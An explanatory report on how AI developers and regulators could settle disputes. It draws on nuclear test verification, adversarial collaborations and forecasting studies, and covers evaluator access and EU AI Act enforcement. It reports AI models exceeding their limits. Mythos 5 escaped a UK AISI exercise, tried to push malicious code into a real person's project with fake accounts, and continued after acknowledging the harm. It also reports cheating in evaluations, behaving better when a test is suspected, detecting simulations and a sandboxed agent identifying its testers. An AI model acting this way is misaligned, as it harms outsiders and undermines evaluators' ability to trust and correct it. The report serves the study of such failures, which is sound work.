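The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a hole roughly ten metres from the one that held the bomb and sent electrical pulses down the cable. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the returning pulses showed how fast it was shortening. A stronger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the scientists could calculate the yield without relying on how well distant rock carries sound. Soviet scientists made their own measurements close to the explosion. Both countries also recorded the tests at seismic stations and exchanged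 the yields of five earlier explosions at each site.

A direct measurement lets scientists calculate the disputed constant. Suppose the cable measures a yield of 120 kilotons, distant stations record magnitude 6.0, and both sides accept *b* = 0.75. Then *a* = 6.0 − 0.75 × log₁₀ 120 = 4.44. One explosion is not enough to determine both constants, so the data on earlier tests were valuable.

In 1989 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström reported that seismic waves from the Soviet test gave a yield within about 10% of the one measured on site. This was strong evidence that seismologists could estimate Soviet yields accurately if they used the right constants. It also made the earlier accusations less plausible, but it could not establish the yield of every past test. The Soviet hosts had chosen the explosion and knew that Americans would be watching.

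Many seismologists were already convinced. In May 1988, before either joint test, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. Press reports in 1986 had said that the CIA had changed its method, which cut its estimates by about a fifth. The experiment's main contribution was probably a measurement that officials in both governments had watched and could accept. In 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

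The treaty took effect only in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October. The agreement on yields also did not settle whether the two countries should stop testing altogether. The Reagan administration had preferred CORRTEX partly because it suited a treaty that permitted tests. The method needs a cable beside a known explosion, so it cannot detect a secret one. Supporters of a complete ban wanted better seismic networks. They and the administration could accept all the 1988 measurements and still disagree about a ban.

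### From a score to a danger

Checking an AI developer's results the way HEI checked Harvard's would be fairly simple once the team had confidential access. The team could draw transcripts at random, grade them again and vary the assumptions. If 250 transcripts contained no grading errors, the 3/*n* rule would put the error rate below about 1.2%. The computing might take days, whereas HEI's statisticians needed two years. But the 15 months HEI took to arrange people and contracts would be much too long.

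Joint tests of AI models raise a problem closer to the one the seismologists faced. The test score is like the magnitude, and the danger the regulator cares about is like the yield. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree that a model completes a practice cyberattack in six out of ten attempts, but disagree about how it would do against a company whose security staff are on duty. Running more attempts would not settle their disagreement, just as a more precise seismometer would not have corrected for the rock beneath Nevada.

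They would need to measure both the score and something closer to the danger on the same model. For instance, both teams could run one preserved version through the practice attack, each with its own tools, and then test it on a copy of a real company's network with human defenders. If the teams' practice scores differed, elicitation would be the likely cause, and they could exchange tools to check. If their scores matched but the model nearly always failed against the defenders, officials would have good reason to treat 60% as less alarming, at least for that kind of network.

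The calibration would not carry over to other models as well as it did to other explosions. Physicists knew the general form of the relation between yield and magnitude, and the rock near Semipalatinsk stayed the same from one test to the next. Nobody has a comparable law connecting test scores with real attacks, and each new model may need its own calibration, as a new test site would. Weak elicitation also lowers a model's score, whereas poor measurement doesn't change the energy an explosion releases. A joint result would therefore be more reliable as a lower bound on a model's capability than as an upper bound.

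In the 1988 experiment, each government also opened a secret site to the other. A developer that hands over its model can ask to see the officials' own tests and evidence in return, since they have no model to offer.

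## Adversarial collaboration and forecasting

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on what to measure, as the two governments did before the 1988 nuclear tests, and also write down what each possible result would mean for their views. Psychologists developed the method for disputes among themselves. Neuroscientists have since used it to test two theories of consciousness, and forecasting researchers have used it to examine disagreements about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

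### How opponents design a test together

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used adversarial collaboration on their own dispute and based a protocol on it. The opponents agree on a test that could change their minds at least a little. Each explains beforehand how they would interpret an unwelcome result. An arbiter whom both trust records the answers so that nobody can misremember them, and also controls the data. Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, so each side may propose another. They publish one article together, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other. They should work to deadlines, because "delay is likely to breed discord."

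The dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Daniel Kahneman had found that people often think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean the two groups combined. He expected the mistake to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", but Kahneman expected it to remain.

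Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, the average estimates were 25 for bank tellers and 40 for Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping an extra question about another occupation, and the estimates were 21 and 22, as he had predicted. Kahneman proposed adding five extra questions, and the mistake returned, with estimates of 14 and 23. Nobody had predicted this pattern. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only part of the explanation, and Kahneman conceded that the mistake disappears under some conditions, but they still disagreed about why. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the experiments in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, and their results were closer to Kahneman's position.

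The method was older than the three had thought. In an *Erratum* (2001), they credited Edwin Locke, who had worked in a similar way with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham and Erez had obtained conflicting results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. They traced much of the difference to their instructions. Latham's experimenters had given reasons for the goals they assigned, while Erez's had only announced them. When two teams get different scores from the same AI model, the cause may be a similarly mundane difference in procedure.

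### Two theories of consciousness

Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. Supporters of integrated information theory identify consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and place it mainly at the back of the brain. Both camps helped design a test, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

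*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for up to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred, but in the main analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes detected both. The method was sensitive enough to detect such pairs elsewhere in the brain.

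Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Some activity there lasted, but the areas didn't stay synchronised. This failure is less conclusive because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas involved.

Neither camp gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, and that a theorist can change the location while keeping the mathematical core. They published separate discussions by the neutral researchers and each camp, and gave no verdict. Workspace theorists have also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. In 2023, after the first results came out, many researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The letter was a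 low point in a debate that PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes as acrimonious at times.

The Cogitate Consortium says the project took seven years. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice. The project's outcome was useful for science because the advance predictions made it hard for either camp to hide a failure. It would be less useful to a regulator, because the camps had not agreed on any action to take if a prediction failed.

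### The first trial on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran what appears to be the first adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records), and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

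The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks and held regular one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers' new attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

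Both groups could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap. The sample was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the study and recommended many of the concerned participants. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe, but it is still striking that participants changed their views so little after extensive discussion.

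The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the main dispute. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median estimates for five of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe risk if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe risk if it happens: sceptics |
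| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
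| US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would not have changed their views at all if the safety researchers had become less worried. A developer and a regulator may likewise trust mainly their own experts, so they have good reason to choose a panel jointly, as DuPont and its neighbours did.

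The METR question did most to bring the groups together, but its effect was small. The median pair for this question were a sceptic with the alias Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%. The gap was 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19.2. Blake thought a positive finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22%. The expected gap is then:

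0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about 5% less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues' own figure is 21.48.) Even this small reduction depends on combining the two probabilities. Using only Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster who expected her estimate to rise or fall on average would already have changed it. Using only Blake's 15%, the gap falls to 20.9, so Blake can expect the question to bring Yael closer.

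### Agreeing about next year but not about 2100

The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group). They disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

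The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Events before 2030 can do little to settle this disagreement. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

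The institute's 2022 tournament, with 169 specialists and superforecasters, also showed no link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, based on the 38 questions resolved so far (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 2025). But many of those questions concerned subjects other than AI, such as the price of hydrogen, so this is weak evidence about whether skill at forecasting AI matters.

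Both superforecasters and specialists had expected slower AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result that superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. In the same survey, the superforecasters' most common answer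 about AI's impact by 2040 was "technology of the century", a level that includes electricity, up from "technology of the decade" nine months earlier. Events may have changed more minds than the 2023 debate did, although the questions were different.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was almost exactly right on a very hard mathematics test (40% against an actual 40.7%) but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. An agency that had planned around the median would have underestimated AI's hacking ability, one of the abilities it most needed to watch.

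### Finding a crux that resolves within months

A dispute about one model has to be settled before 2030, so the parties need to set a date for resolving its crux and choose someone they both trust to determine the answer. Both answers should be plausible, and each party should say beforehand which answer would change its position.

Suppose Anthropic and the government had looked for a crux on the night of the Fable 5 order. A good candidate was whether Amazon's technique let Fable 5 exploit flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 could. The two sides expected opposite answers, and testers could have found out within days. Asking whether anyone would ever find a universal jailbreak would have been much less useful, because the question had no end date and Anthropic already expected that somebody would.

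An alarming event that both sides consider very unlikely makes a poor crux. The sceptics in the 2023 study would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. But they put the chance of this at about 0.2%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. A regulator should still watch for such events, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "red flags", and decide in advance how to respond.

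Poor wording can ruin a promising crux. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power and resources, but one question on this had no value for the median member of either group. One participant complained that the answer depended on who would judge what counted as a demonstration. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also had to revise its report on the expert panel because of confusion over a question that asked people to predict the panel's later judgement. Predicting what experts will say is different from estimating how likely something is. Even the METR question leaves room for argument. The OpenAI agents that broke into other systems in 2026 showed some of the behaviour it describes, but breaking in is not the same as replicating, gathering resources and evading shutdown.

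AI models could save time by making a first pass through hundreds of candidate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds the best systems about as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that sports databases and similar sources can settle some of the benchmark's supposedly real-world questions. Either way, a developer's own model should not pick the questions in a dispute about that developer.

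### People who speak only for themselves

The participants in all these studies represented only themselves. In the AI study they had aliases, so they could change a forecast without consequence. An engineer who writes down that five successful attacks would prove a model dangerous creates a document that could be used in a lawsuit, and the company's executives may not feel bound by it. A government scientist can say what evidence would be convincing but cannot promise that a minister will lift an order. Developers would also resist the rule that lets the arbiter control the data and publish without one side's consent.

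The consciousness researchers had mainly their reputations and favourite theories at stake, and they still found ways to keep those theories. A company with billions in revenue at risk, or an agency that has already announced a ban, is likely to be at least as stubborn. But companies and agencies, unlike most individual scientists, can sign an agreement to act on a result even if they don't believe it. The C8 panel's finding that linked PFOA to kidney cancer bound DuPont whether or not the company was persuaded that PFOA causes the disease. Technical staff from both sides could therefore look for the crux of the dispute in confidential talks, and people with the authority to withdraw a model or lift an order could then sign an agreement on what each side will do after each possible result.

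## Who gets to see and test the AI system

Even if a developer and a regulator agree on the crux of their dispute and promise to act on the answer, someone still needs enough access to the system to find that answer. The developer usually decides who gets access to a frontier model. In late 2026, the main candidates were the two government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, and outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI had invited into their companies.

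### What a fact-finder needs

Testers need the model with and without its safeguards. Someone who has only the public version cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave CAISI and AISI versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Testers also got unreleased filters, documents on how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, and the filters' live scores. Testers can use the scores to see how close a blocked attempt came to succeeding, which speeds up their search for an attack that works.

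The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. This is Anthropic's own account. The company had little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, but its account does not establish that the testers got everything they asked for.

A developer that rations testers' computing power also restricts what they can find. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use in a test changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Two teams that set different limits can therefore get different results from the same model.

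Testers also need the transcripts, the full records of what a model did and how it reasoned. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Testers who see only a score may count a cheat as a success, or miss a dangerous shortcut that the transcript would show.

To explain an incident, investigators need old records and people to question. In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during several of Anthropic's own cyber tests. Anthropic then signed an agreement with the nonprofit METR for an independent investigation. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. Without access to the wider period, the company would decide how far back the investigation goes. But the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, so a company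 that disliked the direction of an investigation could refuse to extend it.

### What developers want to protect

Developers have good reasons not to share everything with everyone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of the company's computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason justifies keeping a working jailbreak from the public, but not from vetted testers whose job is to find jailbreaks. The second is stronger against an evaluator that also works for competitors, such as METR, which by November had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

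Governments also have secrets. Officials may not want to show a developer the test questions they base on intelligence about real attackers, partly because the developer could then train its model to pass.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

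METR had tried a lighter version earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every evaluator should copy this practice, because it lets a company withhold information while still telling readers when that information matters to the conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR listed the private evidence it had seen, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such evidence.

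OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The three are Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI systems. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, hacking and laboratory planning.

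All four work within scopes agreed with OpenAI. That is reasonable for research but could be a serious limit in a dispute, because an assessor studying deception may have no right to follow up signs of a weak cyber filter. Delays could matter just as much. If OpenAI asked for a three-week delay and the assessor agreed, a dispute as short as the one over Fable 5 would end before the finding arrived.

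| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | Who can redact or delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | What the agreed scope covers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| CAISI | The US government, but the developer must agree | Models with and without safeguards, in Anthropic's case | US officials, who told it in 2026 to stop publishing evaluations |
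| UK AISI | The British government, but the developer must agree | The same, when it gets the model | Depends on its terms with the developer |

Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. METR has traditionally relied on donations instead of fees from the companies it evaluates, although Anthropic provides the METR team's workspace and equipment. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on a leading model could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

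*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

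The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, since only a law or a binding contract could fix it. The objection about social ties matters less for a repeatable test than for a judgement about whether a company is acting responsibly. If METR publishes a method that another team can run, readers need not worry about its staff's social ties. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

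These evaluators would have another weakness in a dispute with a regulator, because the developer alone chose them. DuPont's neighbours accepted the C8 panel partly because their own lawyers had interviewed its members. A regulator would find METR's conclusions harder to dismiss if it had approved METR in advance or added a member to the team.

### The models UK AISI did not get

Government testers do not depend on the developer for their jobs, but they still need its permission to test a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. People in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models in future.

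The same thing happened with both companies two weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. According to a Politico report that Kelly summarises, the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

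That explanation doesn't fit well with what had happened before. UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes the institute's tests of that model before its release. Perhaps American agencies had always gone first and had simply finished sooner on those occasions. Either way, UK AISI lost its turn because of where the developers are based. Neither the companies nor the officials publicly claimed that its tests were poor or its security inadequate.

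UK AISI did get access later. It had published results for Opus 5.5 by late October, and it reported on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, as Kovacs describes. The dispute mainly delayed the institute's findings rather than preventing them, but the delay mattered because a developer can fix a weakness before a release without withdrawing a product that people already use. The episode also showed that a third party can stop a joint test even when the developer and the testers are both willing.

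### Two investigations of one test

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst run, the model left the exercise, tried to get malicious code into a stranger's real software project, and used fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. AISI found no real-world harm.

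UK AISI and Anthropic then each investigated and published their results on the same day, 23 October. Unusually, UK AISI rather than the developer held the transcripts, because it had run the test. Anthropic held the records of how it had trained the model. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and that a larger group could read redacted copies. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a third review.

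Both sides were partly at fault. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. The Record reports that it admitted its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. According to Cyber Daily, a configuration error left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods, and the testers had not told them to leave real people alone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted in August that the institute could not at first tell when the model had understood that its actions were real. If Mythos 5 had believed that everyone it met was part of the exercise, the test design would deserve much more of the blame.

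UK AISI designed an experiment to check this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises it, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. On long tasks, a model relies on regular automatic summaries of its earlier work. The investigators took the summary from just before a key step of the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the outside world's responses, or asked it whether continuing would harm anyone. They did 225 runs per model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

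After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. By the 3/*n* rule, 25 attacks in 25 runs mean that the true rate under those conditions is probably at least 88%. When the investigators added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If the attacks had been an honest mistake, they should have stopped once the model had the facts, so this is strong evidence that confusion was not the main cause.

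Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it finish its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the convenient answer, that the maintainer was simulated. They concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had already named motivated reasoning and a failure of operational security as problems in its own, separate incidents.

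For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic studied the worst transcript closely, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 had overstepped, out of 43 runs with that model. If both sides counted the same way, all the other models together accounted for only one of the ten bad runs. Anthropic did not play down its findings; *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the behaviour severe.

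The two investigations therefore agree on what happened, what the test conditions were and how serious the model's conduct was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both also found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. The investigations disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models behave better because their training improved or because they are aware of being tested.

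In a second UK AISI experiment, with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for the older Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 never did it in 300 runs. (The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning before the test ended in 153 of 200 runs.) But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot rule out that this suspicion explains the improvement.

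A short calculation shows why this matters. Taken at face value, 300 clean runs put the true rate below about 1%. Suppose, however, that a model suspects a test in 270 of those runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 runs then say anything about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 30 clean runs only put that rate below about 10%. (Even this is optimistic, since the institute ran each scenario three times and repeated runs are not fully independent.)

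More access could settle the question. Anthropic could give UK AISI versions of Opus 5.5 from before and after the training meant to improve its conduct. Testers with access to the model's internals might also be able to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, then repeat the scenarios. If the model still didn't attack outsiders, Anthropic could fairly credit its training. If attacks became common, the improvement would be mostly an effect of the test. Anthropic and UK AISI would have to run the best version of this experiment together, because it needs both Anthropic's model and UK AISI's credibility.

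The reports are less independent than their separate publication suggests, because the teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked. UK AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, in its own version of a testing tool that Anthropic had published. The results reflected badly on Anthropic, so Opus 5 showed no obvious bias towards its maker. But it was also used to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, and UK AISI could easily have checked for bias by regrading a sample by hand or with another company's model.

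The low legal stakes also helped, because Anthropic risked less by cooperating with UK AISI than it would have with a regulator. Even so, the full investigation took 87 days from the discovery of the incident, almost five times as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted.

### Testing without handing over secrets

Better test environments can reduce what each side has to reveal or risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that during its pause of about two months after the incident, it restricted internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened, and reconsidered how it designs its tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

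The safest option is to simulate everything, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. No real person can get hurt, but a model that detects the simulation may behave differently. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. A simulation that works on this year's models may be useless for testing next year's if they can detect it.

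Sandboxes, which are closed environments that run real software, can reveal information to the AI systems inside them. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name and a staff member's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, any details of a government's tests that reach the model could end up in the company's logs. Officials with classified test questions would need a firm agreement about those logs, or a copy of the model on their own machines.

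A more ambitious method would protect both sides' secrets. Some chips have a secure enclave, a protected area that even the owner of the machine cannot read. The developer and the regulator first check a signed record of the program that will run inside. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, the regulator sends in encrypted test questions, and only the results they agreed on come out. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two early uses of related tools by the nonprofit OpenMined. In one, outside researchers studied social media companies' recommendation systems without direct access to user data. The other was a trial with UK AISI that used harmless stand-ins for the secret model and questions. The trial is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a frontier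 model spread over many chips.

An enclave suits a closed question, such as how many of 500 secret requests get past a filter. It could also prove that the testers examined the same version that customers use, if the developer registers a digital fingerprint of the model beforehand. It would have helped little with the July incident, because the important evidence was in the transcripts and the investigators kept changing the test as they learned more. For that kind of dispute, someone whom both sides trust has to read the transcripts.

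## What the law does with a disputed finding

UK AISI and Anthropic could each publish an account of the Mythos 5 incident and take no further action, because UK AISI cannot penalise anyone. A regulator has to decide what to do with a finding, and the developer can challenge that decision. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, officials in Brussels and California both asked whether the company had properly assessed and managed the risk of losing control of its agents. OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and complies with the law. The next steps depend heavily on the legal system, because the European Commission can test a model, demand changes and impose a fine, while California's AI safety law mainly lets the state ask a court whether OpenAI kept its own promises.

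### The European procedure

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

Under Article 90, a dispute can begin with the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts separate from the UN's. If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with the facts and their reasons. The alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can open a case without one.

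Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information by a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, some of whom may come from the scientific panel. An expert could therefore raise an alert and later judge whether it was justified. The Commission would do better to exclude anyone who supported the alert, much as the selection committee for the breast implant panel excluded scientists who had taken a public position.

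Under Article 93, the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That wording suits rare catastrophes better than the C8 panel's more-likely-than-not standard did, but it is vague. A developer and the Commission could read the same test result and disagree about whether it raises such a concern.

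Before any of these demands, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If, during a dialogue about remedies, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This would probably be faster than a full case, and the developer would know what it had to do. But the dialogue is optional, and a binding commitment need not settle any facts. A company could agree to install a better filter without anyone establishing whether the old one was dangerous, which is roughly how the Fable 5 dispute ended.

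Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. It can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, which makes it harder for a developer to win a dispute by withholding evidence.

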